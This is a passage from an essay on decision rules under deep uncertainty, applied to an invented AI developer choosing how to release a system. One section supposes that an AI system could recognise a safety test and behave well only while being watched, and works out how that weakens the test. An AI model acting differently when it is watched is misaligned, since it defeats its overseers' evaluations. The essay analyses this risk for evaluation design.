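Each p in the first layer is one assignment of probabilities to outcomes, such as the cautious team's. The second layer, μ, gives the probability that each p is the right one, which is 0.3 for the cautious team's p here. The function φ turns each expected value into a score, and the developer then averages the scores.

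If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected value. If φ is a curve that flattens as values rise, losing 50 units lowers the score by more than gaining 50 units raises it, so an option loses value when the teams disagree about it. Klibanoff and colleagues' main example is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of such disagreement. With a at 0.01, the average score for full release is

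−(0.7 × exp(−0.793) + 0.3 × exp(0.263)) = −0.707.

A guaranteed 34.7 units would have the same score, so full release is worth 34.7 units under this rule. The table gives results for other values of a.

| a | Full release | Limited release | Weight on the cautious team above which limited release is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (expected value) | 47.6 | 34.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 34.7 | 34.6 | 0.30 |
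| 0.02 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 0.19 |
| Extremely large (maxmin) | −26.3 | 27.4 | 0 |

Limited release loses little value until a is very large, because the teams nearly agree about it. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that maxmin is the extreme case, in which the dislike of ambiguity is infinite.

Unlike maxmin, this rule has the advantage of separating beliefs from attitudes. Two board members could agree that the cautious team has a 30% chance of being right and still choose differently because one has a higher a. Under maxmin, a board member who uses a wide range of probabilities might know less than a colleague or might be more cautious, and nobody could tell which from the range alone.

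But people can dispute the second layer as easily as the first. When a is 0.02, someone who gives the cautious team 0.15 should choose full release, and someone who gives it 0.25 should choose limited release. The evidence for either figure is no better than the evidence for the teams' own weights.

The developer also has to decide which probabilities belong in which layer. So far the first layer has contained the two teams' overall accident probabilities. It could instead contain forecasts A, B and C, with second-layer weights of 0.58, 0.265 and 0.155, found by averaging the teams' weights in the same 70:30 proportion. The overall accident probability and the expected values are unchanged. But with a at 0.01, the value of full release falls from 34.7 units to −39.2, because the rule now counts the −200 under C separately, whereas each team's figure averaged it with the results under A and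 B. Limited release is still worth 34.2.

The case for using the forecasts is reasonable. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the rule a foundation in the special case where the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. If A, B or C is right, a very long series of releases would show an accident rate of 0.0001, 0.002 or 0.03 respectively, but not the optimistic team's 0.00207, which is an average of the three.

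Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, asks why anyone who can state exact second-layer probabilities shouldn't multiply the layers together. A 20% chance of a 50% chance of winning a prize is a 10% chance of winning, yet a person using the smooth rule may treat them differently. According to Hill, Marinacci, one of the rule's inventors, replies that randomness in the world differs from ignorance about how the world works, and that people may reasonably dislike ignorance more.

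Hill answers that the rule still leaves out how confident the experts are. One panel might be very sure of its second-layer probabilities, while another is unsure but gives the same figures when pressed. The smooth rule leads to the same choice for both panels because it uses only the figures. This is a serious objection for the developer, whose 0.3 would be a guess made under pressure.

### Penalties for straying from a trusted forecast

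The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent studied how to choose policies that would still work if a trusted economic forecast were wrong. In a general form of their approach, which Hill describes, the value of an option is

the minimum, over all p, of (expected value under p + c(p)).

One way to understand the formula is to imagine an opponent who picks the forecast that is worst for the developer's chosen option, but must give the developer c(p) as a penalty for picking it. The trusted forecast has no penalty. In Hansen and Sargent's version, the penalty grows with a statistical measure of how far a forecast is from the trusted one.

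For example, suppose the developer trusts the optimistic team and sets a penalty of 30 units on the cautious team's forecast. Full release is worth 79.3 under the first forecast and −26.3 + 30 = 3.7 under the second, so its value is the lower figure, 3.7. Limited release is better, at 37.9. Full release becomes better if the penalty is more than about 64 units. The developer can also set a penalty on forecast D, the pessimistic account of interacting copies. With any penalty above 60 units, D no longer makes holding better than limited release, so the developer can take D into account without letting it determine the decision.

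The penalties are hard to choose. Hill objects that they mix beliefs with attitudes, since a low penalty on D could mean either that the developer finds D plausible or that the developer is very cautious. The penalties also have to be exact numbers, but experts may only be able to say that one forecast is more credible than another.

### The same probability at different stakes

Hill's own proposal starts instead from the idea that the more someone stands to lose, the more confident they should be in a probability before relying on it. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) illustrates this with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a new factory. Its fumes would damage maize if the wind carried them to nearby farms. Experts disagree about how likely that is, but a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their views fairly well, and the governor approves the factory.

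The project falls through, and a company asks to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen would travel on the same winds, so the probability of contamination is the same, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times greater. The governor now hesitates. Under expected value, hesitating would be a mistake, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand can't change which option is best. The same is true under maxmin with a fixed set of probabilities.

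Hill turns the story into bets on an urn of a million balls. The governor is certain that at most 10,000 are red, and his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A small bet wins $10,000 if the next ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. If he relies on the advisers, the bet is worth at least $9,989.90. If he relies only on what he is certain of, it could be worth as little as −$100. A large bet multiplies all these amounts by a thousand. Hill thinks the governor can reasonably trust the advisers' estimate for the small bet but not for the large one, and so accept the first and refuse the second.

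The smooth rule can also become more cautious as the stakes rise. With the exponential function, multiplying every value by ten has the same effect as multiplying a by ten. A developer with a = 0.002 should choose full release in the original example, but limited release if every gain and loss is ten times larger. But Hill shows that the smooth rule can't describe a governor who uses the advisers' estimate for small bets and ignores it completely whenever he could lose more than $10 million.

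### From nested ranges to a choice

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* adapts Hill's proposal, called the confidence approach, for people who have to act on several rival forecasts. It has five steps:

1. Write down a series of ranges for the probability, each one containing the range before it.
2. Judge how well the evidence supports each range, and group the ranges into confidence levels such as low, medium and high. Keep the narrowest range at each level.
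3. Rate the stakes of the decision, for example from 0 to 1.
4. Use a cautiousness function, which states the confidence level required at each level of stakes, to select a range.
5. Apply a decision rule, such as maxmin, to the selected range.

A wider range deserves at least as much confidence as any narrower range inside it. Someone who is confident that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.5 must be at least as confident that it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The wider claim is safer but less useful, and a decision-maker using this method must choose how much precision to give up.

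Confidence levels should mean the same thing in every decision. Otherwise, someone could label the best-supported of several weak claims "high" and use it for a decision that could kill people. If the evidence is poor, even the widest range on the list might deserve only medium confidence.

### Pricing a hurricane policy

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* works through an invented insurance contract. An insurer will pay $100,000 if a hurricane hits Fort Lauderdale in 2021. It has to hold that amount in reserve, which costs 5% a year, or $5,000. To cover its costs, it must charge at least $5,000 plus $100,000 times the probability of a hurricane.

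The average of the ten forecast probabilities, weighted by how well each forecast has scored in the past, is 0.0072, which makes the minimum price $5,720. If underwriters double the probability as a safety margin, the minimum price rises to $6,440.

To use the confidence approach, the insurer starts with the best-scoring forecast, 0.0070, and widens the range by adding the others in order of score. It considers treating any range that covers at least eight forecasts as high confidence. But scientists built the eighth model for a different region and doubt its results for Florida, so the insurer requires nine.

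| Probability used | Range | Highest probability | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.0070 only | 0.0070 | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | – | 0.0072 | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.0068 to 0.0076 | 0.0076 | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.0061 to 0.0091 | 0.0091 | $5,910 |
| Doubled average | – | 0.0144 | $6,440 |

The contract is the insurer's whole business, but nobody's life depends on it, so the insurer rates the stakes at 0.75. Its cautiousness function requires low confidence for stakes below 0.6, medium confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, and high confidence above that. The insurer therefore uses the medium-confidence range of probabilities and, under maxmin, bases the price on the highest probability in that range, which gives $5,760.

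The price differences look small because the cost of the reserve makes up most of each price. If the insurer sold 20 such contracts and spread the same reserve across them, the minimum prices would be $970 with the average, $1,010 with medium confidence and $1,690 with the doubled probability. According to the paper, the extra cost of doubling the probability results from unjustified caution.

That criticism is fair if the ten forecasts cover the main scientific views, as the example assumes. But if the forecasts all share an error, the underwriters' doubled figure might be closer to the truth. The confidence approach wouldn't reveal the error, because the insurer built all its ranges from those forecasts. The approach's advantage over doubling is that the insurer has to state how much confidence it requires and why, and can apply the same policy to its next contract.

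### The developer's ranges

The AI developer could use the geometric pool of its teams' weights as its central estimate. The medium range could run from the optimistic team's accident probability to the cautious team's. The high range could allow any weights on forecasts A, B and C, and a top range could also include forecast D. The table shows the lowest expected value of each option across each range.

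| Confidence level | Accident probability, full release | Full release | Limited release | Holding | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0055 | 44.6 | 34.5 | 0 | Full release |
| Medium | 0.0021 to 0.0126 | −26.3 | 27.4 | 0 | Limited release |
| High | 0.0001 to 0.03 | −200 | 10 | 0 | Limited release |
| Very high | 0.0001 to 0.1 | −900 | −60 | 0 | Holding |

Requiring only low confidence would be hard to defend for a decision that could cause a severe accident. Medium and high confidence both lead to limited release, so people don't need to agree on which of the two to require. They would still have to decide whether the stakes are so great that they should require very high confidence.

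The same developer might also have a minor product with the same accident probabilities but gains and losses a thousand times smaller. If low confidence is enough for those stakes, the developer should release that product in full. A developer maximizing expected value would choose the same option for both products.

The developer doesn't have to use maxmin in the last step. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) develops a theory in which a person has no settled preference between two options if their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. With the medium range, this theory gives the same result as the discarding rules. The developer can rule out holding but still needs another way to choose between full and limited release. Leaving that choice open is arguably more honest than settling it with maxmin.

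### Who decides how much confidence is enough

Hill recommends that experts supply the ranges and the confidence levels, and that policymakers supply the cautiousness function. He imagines that Ann and Bob hold the same beliefs about an urn with an unknown mixture of balls. Both think, with moderate confidence, that the probability of drawing black is between 0.25 and 0.75. With $1 billion at stake, Bob is willing to rely on that range, but Ann will rely only on her certainty that the probability is between 0 and 1. More expertise about urns wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about how much caution is appropriate.

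An insurer could set the cautiousness function as company policy. Where the public bears the risk, *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* suggests looking to public and political debate for this function. A safety team could then report its ranges without also deciding how cautious everyone else should be.

One of Hill's versions rates the stakes of each option by its worst possible outcome. An accident would leave the developer with −9,900 units after full release and −9,960 after limited release, because limited release brings smaller benefits. Limited release therefore counts as the higher-stakes option, even though it makes an accident ten times less likely. If the boundary between two confidence levels fell between those figures, the developer would judge limited release by a wider range of probabilities than full release. The developer can avoid this by rating the decision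 as a whole and using one range for every option.

Roussos acknowledges that the approach offers several ways to be cautious. Maxmin is already pessimistic, a strict cautiousness function makes it more so, and rating the stakes by the worst outcome may add still more caution. A developer could be cautious at all three points without noticing the combined effect. Roussos says nobody yet knows which cautiousness function, used with maxmin, would match a given Hurwicz weight on the worst case, and he thinks the problem needs more work.

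Roussos also answers the complaint that the insurer ends up using 0.0076, which comes from a forecast it considers worse than its best one. He replies that the insurer can use maxmin to choose an action without endorsing a probability. If low confidence were enough, the insurer would use the best forecast alone. He is right, but in both the insurance and AI examples the choice depends only on the highest probability in the range. The developer has to compare that figure with the earlier break-even probabilities, 0.0067 and 0.04, so it still has to defend one number.

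Hill also shows that someone whose betting prices change with the stakes can avoid a series of bets that guarantees a loss, provided they never accept worse odds as the stakes rise. He doesn't claim to remove the problems that can arise over a sequence of choices, such as the reversal of plans under maxmin. He thinks a method that can handle severe uncertainty is worth having despite these problems.

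### Finding a central estimate

The nested ranges need a central estimate to start from. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* recommends using the forecast with the best record if there is enough data and a suitable scoring rule. If several reasonable scoring rules rank different forecasts first, the central estimate can be a range that covers all of those forecasts. It could also be a forecast that experts agree is best for reasons other than its record. The decision-maker can then add the remaining forecasts in order of quality or, without a reliable ranking, in order of their distance from the central estimate.

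The developer can't score its forecasts, so it used the geometric pool. Linear pooling would have favoured limited release even at low confidence. The choice of formula matters much less here than under expected value, because limited release is best at medium and high confidence with either formula.

Another option is to treat every forecast equally, as climate scientists sometimes do. They take the average as the centre, measure how widely the forecasts are spread, and assume that the errors follow a bell curve. The middle 50% of the curve gives one range, and the middle 80% gives a wider one. This method suits forecasts that cluster around a middle value, so it works badly for forecasts A, B and C, which differ by a factor of 300. Their average is 0.0107, and the middle 80% of the curve runs from about −0.007 to 0.028, although a probability can't be negative.

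In some cases no forecast or average is good enough to use as the central estimate. The paper discusses an argument by the climate scientist David Stainforth and colleagues that the best climate simulations can't provide a reliable one. On this view, the simulations show a range of outcomes that people shouldn't dismiss, and the true uncertainty is at least that wide. The paper describes this as an extreme view but includes it as a limiting case.

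If A, B and C are like this, the whole range from 0.0001 to 0.03 deserves only low confidence. Maxmin then favours limited release even for low-stakes decisions. For higher stakes, the developer needs a wider range, but the forecasts don't determine how much wider. In the extreme, the range runs from 0 to 1 and maxmin favours holding. To justify any release, someone would have to give a good reason to think the accident probability is below 0.04. The confidence approach therefore gives the least guidance when the evidence is weakest, although it shows what further evidence the developer would need.

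### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, already reports probability and confidence separately. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* describes a likelihood scale with seven levels, each standing for a range of probabilities. For example, "likely" means above 66% and "very likely" means above 90%. A separate confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The panel's 2013 report stated with medium confidence that a doubling of carbon dioxide was very unlikely to warm the planet by more than 6°C.

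Keeping the likelihood and confidence scales separate avoids hiding doubts about the forecast in the likelihood rating. In 2013, the IPCC labelled temperature ranges covering the middle 90% of its simulation results "likely" instead of "very likely", to allow for things the simulations might have missed. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* argues that calling such a range "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence would be clearer. A reader could then choose the statement that suited the stakes.

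*Climate change assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) examined how decision-makers could use the panel's two scales, and *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* (Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, 2018) proposed a clearer link between them. Scientists would sort the available forecasts into tiers by plausibility. The top tier alone might support medium-confidence statements, and the top two tiers together would support high-confidence ones. At either level, the scientists would answer a question by reporting the lowest and highest probabilities from the included forecasts.

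*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel couldn't apply this approach consistently. If the probabilities described real randomness in the climate, confidence could mean the probability that the right forecast is in the set, but most of the spread between forecasts comes from incomplete knowledge. If the probabilities express what scientists believe given all the evidence, the panel would need many forecasts that each account for all of it, and few exist. The panel would also need a principled way to rank forecasts that rest on the same evidence but start from different assumptions, and the paper finds none in the literature.

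Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) replied to a critique of the proposal in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. They describe the proposal as a gradual tidying of language the panel already uses, meant to make the panel's findings more consistent and its confidence judgements more useful for decisions. A method can serve that purpose without a complete theory of how to rank forecasts.

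The criticism applies strongly to the AI developer, because its two teams have the same test results. A range always deserves at least as much confidence as any narrower range inside it, but this rule doesn't determine which way to widen a range. One expert could propose a medium-confidence range of 0.0001 to 0.006, and another could propose 0.005 to 0.03. Both contain the central estimate of 0.0055, and both fit inside the high-confidence range. Under maxmin, the first leads to full release and the second to limited release.

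## Testing, waiting and releasing in stages

All the rules so far apply to a fixed body of evidence. The developer could instead delay the final choice to gather more. Its two teams disagree about how likely forecast C is to be right, but they can agree that finding out would be useful and agree on what to do with the answer.

### The value of a perfect test

The value of information is how much the expected value of a decision rises if the decision-maker sees a test result before choosing. Suppose a test could show for certain which of A, B and C is right. The developer would release the system in full under A or B, for 99 or 80 units, and in limited form under C, for 10 units. To the optimistic team, the decision would then be worth

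0.70 × 99 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 = 89.8 units.

Without the test, the team's best option is worth 79.3 units, so the test is worth 10.5. The cautious team's weights give 57.7 units with the test and 27.4 without it, so the test is worth 30.3 to that team. These figures assume a perfect test, so they are the most that any real test of which forecast is right could be worth to each team.

Information is valuable only if it could change the choice. A study that showed whether A or B is nearer the truth but revealed nothing about C would help neither team, because neither team's choice depends on how it splits the remaining weight between A and B. Both teams should therefore want to study C first, even though one of them thinks C is probably wrong.

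### An imperfect test

A more realistic test would look for signs that the system behaves differently in use. Suppose it flags the system 80% of the time if C is right and 10% of the time if C is wrong. The optimistic team then expects a flag with probability

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135.

Cases where C is right account for 0.04 of that, so a flag raises the team's weight on C from 0.05 to 0.04/0.135, or 0.296. The table gives the results for both teams.

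| | Chance of this result | Weight on C | Accident probability | Full release | Limited release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic team, before the test | – | 0.05 | 0.0021 | 79.3 | 37.9 |
| Optimistic team, flag | 13.5% | 0.296 | 0.0093 | 6.9 | 30.7 |
| Optimistic team, no flag | 86.5% | 0.012 | 0.0009 | 90.6 | 39.1 |
| Cautious team, before the test | – | 0.40 | 0.0126 | −26.3 | 27.4 |
| Cautious team, flag | 38% | 0.842 | 0.0254 | −154.3 | 14.6 |
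| Cautious team, no flag | 62% | 0.129 | 0.0048 | 52.1 | 35.2 |

Both teams choose limited release after a flag and full release without one. The optimistic team gains 23.8 units by switching to limited release when there is a flag, which it expects 13.5% of the time, so the test is worth about 3.2 units to it. The cautious team gains 16.9 units by switching to full release when there is no flag, which has a probability of 62%, so the test is worth about 10.5 units to it. Both teams should want to run the test if it costs less than 3.2 units.

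The teams still disagree afterwards. One gives C a weight of 0.30 after a flag, and the other gives it 0.84. But both weights are above the critical weight of about a fifth, and both are below it if there is no flag. This also helps a developer that won't combine the teams' weights, because maxmin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule all select the same option when it is best across the whole range of the teams' weights.

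### When the agreement breaks down

The teams agreed on what to do because they accepted the same error rates. Suppose the cautious team thinks the test would catch only half the systems for which C is right. After a result without a flag, it would still put a weight of 0.27 on C, so it would choose limited release whatever the test showed. With false alarms at 10%, the test has to catch at least 68% of such systems to change this team's choice. The optimistic team worries instead about false alarms. If the test catches 80% of such systems but gives false alarms more than about 16% of the time, this team would release the system in full even after a flag.

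The developer could estimate the false-alarm rate by testing older systems with a long safe record. The other rate is harder to measure because it requires systems for which C is known to be right. Engineers could build models with hidden flaws for this purpose, but the teams might argue about whether those models resemble the real one.

An AI system might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* points to growing evidence, some of it from the AI company Anthropic, that present-day systems are beginning to show this kind of situational awareness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system of the kind C describes would recognise the test, and that it would then set off a flag no more often than a safe system. The test's detection rate would fall from 80% to 45%, and no result would change either team's original choice. For the cautious team,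 even an 18% chance of recognition would make the test useless.

More tests help only if they would miss a dangerous system for different reasons. If ten tests had independent errors and the system passed them all, the cautious team's weight on C would fall to about one in five million. If all ten had the same blind spot, the last nine would add nothing and the weight would stay at 0.129. An intermediate case is more likely. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that a dangerous system could recognise every test the developer might run. The weight on C then can't fall below about 0.06, however many tests the system passes. If that chance is above 36%, the team would not accept full release after any number of passes. The developer should therefore run a different kind of test next, perhaps one that examines the system's internal workings instead of its answers.

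### Choices that cannot be reversed

Testing takes time, and the developer has to decide what to do with the system meanwhile. If the developer publishes the system's parameters, or weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. If it hosts the system on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet, it can cut off access later.

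The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this difference in 1974 for irreversible environmental decisions. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises their result as a positive "quasi-option value" in staying able to act differently as information arrives, when the consequences are uncertain. Claude Henry showed in the same year that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too readily. *Metis AI* criticises ordinary expected-value reasoning for treating such a decision as a single calculation, but the error is leaving out the later choice, which the developer can include.

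Suppose the system will be useful for 24 months, its benefits and accident risk build up evenly over that time, and the imperfect test takes one month. After the test, the developer follows the result if it still can.

| What the developer does during the test | Optimistic team | Cautious team |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the system back | 79.1 | 36.3 |
| Gives limited hosted access | 80.7 | 37.4 |
| Gives full hosted access | 82.4 | 35.2 |
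| Publishes the parameters | 79.3 | −26.3 |

If full release means publishing the parameters, both teams prefer to start with limited access. The optimistic team would publish at once only if the test took more than about 1.7 months. If full release means hosted access, the teams disagree about the first month, but neither loses much by accepting the other's preference. The optimistic team would lose 1.7 units and the cautious team 2.2 units, compared with 41.4 and 53.7 units when they were choosing for the system's whole life.

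Economists call a step of this kind a real option, by analogy with a financial contract that gives its owner the right to buy something later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which studies how firms should adopt AI, says a sequence of decisions qualifies only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, a limit on its losses, and a real decision still to make. A trial whose result can't change the release plan fails the last condition. Limited release only partly meets the second, because an accident during the trial would still cause a loss of 10,000 units, a risk included in the table.

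### Gradual adoption

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may have very harmful uses. In their example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each sector using the technology at that point has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. A sector that can't stop suffers yearly damage of between one and five times its output.

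If time passes without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls, by Bayes' rule, from 20% to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the formula for adoption implies that 3% of sectors should be using it after 20 years, 29% after 30, and all of them after a little over 40.

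If the technology instead raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The benefits are larger, but so is the damage, which grows with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also reduces the loss from a short delay, since most of the benefits come later anyway. The case for slow adoption depends on the damage being large. In sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the value of what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

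Firms bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt the technology too quickly. A single tax on its use would slow them down but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can improve matters by barring it from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is lower. A developer can do something similar by initially withholding the abilities that could do the most harm.

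The slow timetable depends on a disputed probability. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% because it is twice the 10% they cite from a survey of experts on existential risk from AI. With 2% in their formula, full adoption takes about 14 years. They say that readers should interpret the results with caution and that all the main inputs are very uncertain.

### Learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) questions this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans calls it "lab learning" and considers the alternative, in which people discover harm only through use.

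Gans's model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible users who adopt it. Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, causes damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The table gives the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 draft because some of the draft's final formulas contain algebraic slips.

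| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

Even a fairly pessimistic planner should adopt the technology in full to find out whether it is harmful, provided people can stop using it later. If they can't, an optimist should adopt it more slowly and a mild pessimist should try it on a modest scale. The prospect of learning makes the optimist's and pessimist's choices more similar, as it did for the developer's teams.

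Gans's argument is strong for harms that are frequent and limited, and his examples include misinformation and lost jobs. Forecast B partly fits, because the developer would see many small breaches of its safeguards. The argument is harder to apply to Forecast C. If tests are a poor guide to how the system behaves in use, the developer would learn most by deploying it, but the first clear sign of danger could be the severe accident itself.

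*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both from expanding a technology and from the passage of time, but can't later scale the technology back. The firm gains more than society does if things go well, or bears less of the harm if they go badly. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that rises as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets this cap by working out how fast it would choose to expand the technology, using only what it knows.

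The cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows privately. A firm that goes slower than the cap must have its own reason to wait, and the regulator, which cares more about the harm, has at least as much reason to want the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The regulator might later have reason to abandon a tax or subsidy that pushed the firm to stop at a particular point.

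This is a good answer to the problem of firms knowing more than regulators. It doesn't settle a dispute over likelihood weights, because in the model everyone starts with the same probability that the technology is dangerous. A regulator would set a higher cap with the optimistic team's weights than with the cautious team's.

### The cost of waiting

Delay can also lead to deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if the only aim is to benefit people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would let medicine raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than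 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

A more useful comparison is between launching now and launching after further safety research. Bostrom assumes that this research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and calculates the best delay.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
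| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of 2.5%. About 2.5% of people would die of other causes during that year, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out and the best delay is short. The results depend heavily on how much people value distant years of life. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the best delay in the 20% example rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If the risk is 50% and never falls, the same discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

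Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which the system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the test results, rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected value rises in both scenarios because systems that pass can launch sooner than those that fail.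 He says the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, most people's actual preferences, and consent. He doubts that many people would accept a large chance of being killed in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and leaves out other important factors. Haggstrom's objections are good reasons not to use the table as a launch schedule. But they don't remove the harm of delay, and anyone who argues for waiting should say what the wait will achieve and how long it will take.

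### What incident-free use proves

A developer may hope that a long period of safe use will settle the matter. Suppose each use has the same small probability p of causing an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

After n uses without an accident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for p, the probability of an accident per use. If p were any higher, such a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

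| Upper limit on the probability per use | Incident-free uses needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The developer cares about the probability of an accident over the whole release, so these numbers would not be enough, even if a popular AI system could reach them. Full release is best only if that probability is below 0.0067. For a release of a billion uses, the probability per use has to be below 6.7 in a trillion. The developer would need about 450 billion incident-free uses to support that limit, 450 times as many as it plans in total. The ratio is the same for a release of any size, so no trial smaller than the release could provide this evidence by counting accidents alone.

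An accident-free limited release would give the teams even less evidence about C than an accident-free full release. The cautious team's weight on C would fall only from 0.400 to 0.399.

The rule also assumes that later uses will be like earlier ones, but three million uses by ordinary customers are poor evidence about the first use by a determined attacker. Jones and colleagues note that a trial with real users can partly correct for the difference between test requests and real ones, but not for changes over time. Criminals may take months to find a way round a safeguard and then share it widely.

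### Designing a release that teaches something

If severe accidents are too rare to count, the developer has to count a related event that happens more often. It could record each time the system, once in use, takes a kind of action it never took in tests. Suppose both teams agree that this would happen about once in 1,000 uses if C is right and once in 10,000 if C is wrong. The developer gives limited access to the system and has people check 3,000 uses.

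| Incidents in 3,000 uses | Chance if C is wrong | Chance if C is right | Optimistic team's weight on C | Cautious team's weight on C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 5% | 0.004 | 0.04 | Both choose full release |
| 1 | 22% | 15% | 0.03 | 0.31 | Teams disagree |
| 2 or more | 4% | 80% | 0.26 or higher | 0.82 or higher | Both choose limited release |

The teams can write down a rule before the trial starts: widen access after no incidents, check another 3,000 uses after one, and keep access limited after two or more. This is easier to agree on in advance because, once an incident has happened, people who want a full release will look for reasons not to count it, and people who oppose a full release may start counting things that nobody had thought important before.

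This reasoning depends on the two incident rates and on the assumption that a system with few such incidents is less likely to cause a severe accident. Both are judgements that the teams could dispute, as they might dispute a test's error rates. But people can check a claim about an event that happens once in 1,000 uses and correct it within weeks.

The developer also has to collect the right evidence from the beginning. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI to diagnose patients and report the same accuracy of 94%. The first hospital introduces the AI at random so that it can compare results with and without the AI. It also records when doctors overrule the AI, watches for changes in performance, and keeps records that outsiders can check. The second lets doctors use the AI whenever they find it helpful and records only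 the accuracy. Only the first hospital can show whether the AI improved anything, because the second can't later recover the information it didn't collect.

Evidence can also go out of date. If the developer updates the system halfway through the trial, the first 1,500 uses are evidence about a different system. The update might be harmless, so the rule should also cover when to restart the count. Outsiders who rely on the results also need a way to check them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that the people who know most about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully.

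Finally, the developer must be able and willing to withdraw access. Hosting the system makes withdrawal technically possible, but it becomes harder as people come to depend on the system. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to stop using AI chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. A hospital would have similar difficulty if it had dismissed the staff who used to do the work. The developer could keep the first stage small enough that users still have another way to do the job, and practise switching the system off before it needs to.

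## Fixing the rule in advance and deciding who applies it

The developer in the invented example now has forecasts, weights, several decision rules and a plan for a trial. If it chooses the rule last, it can still get almost any answer it wants. With the same two teams and the same test results, geometric pooling favours full release, linear pooling favours limited release, and maxmin favours holding if someone adds forecast D. A manager who has seen all these results can pick a method that gives the answer they prefer, and truthfully say that serious people defend that method.

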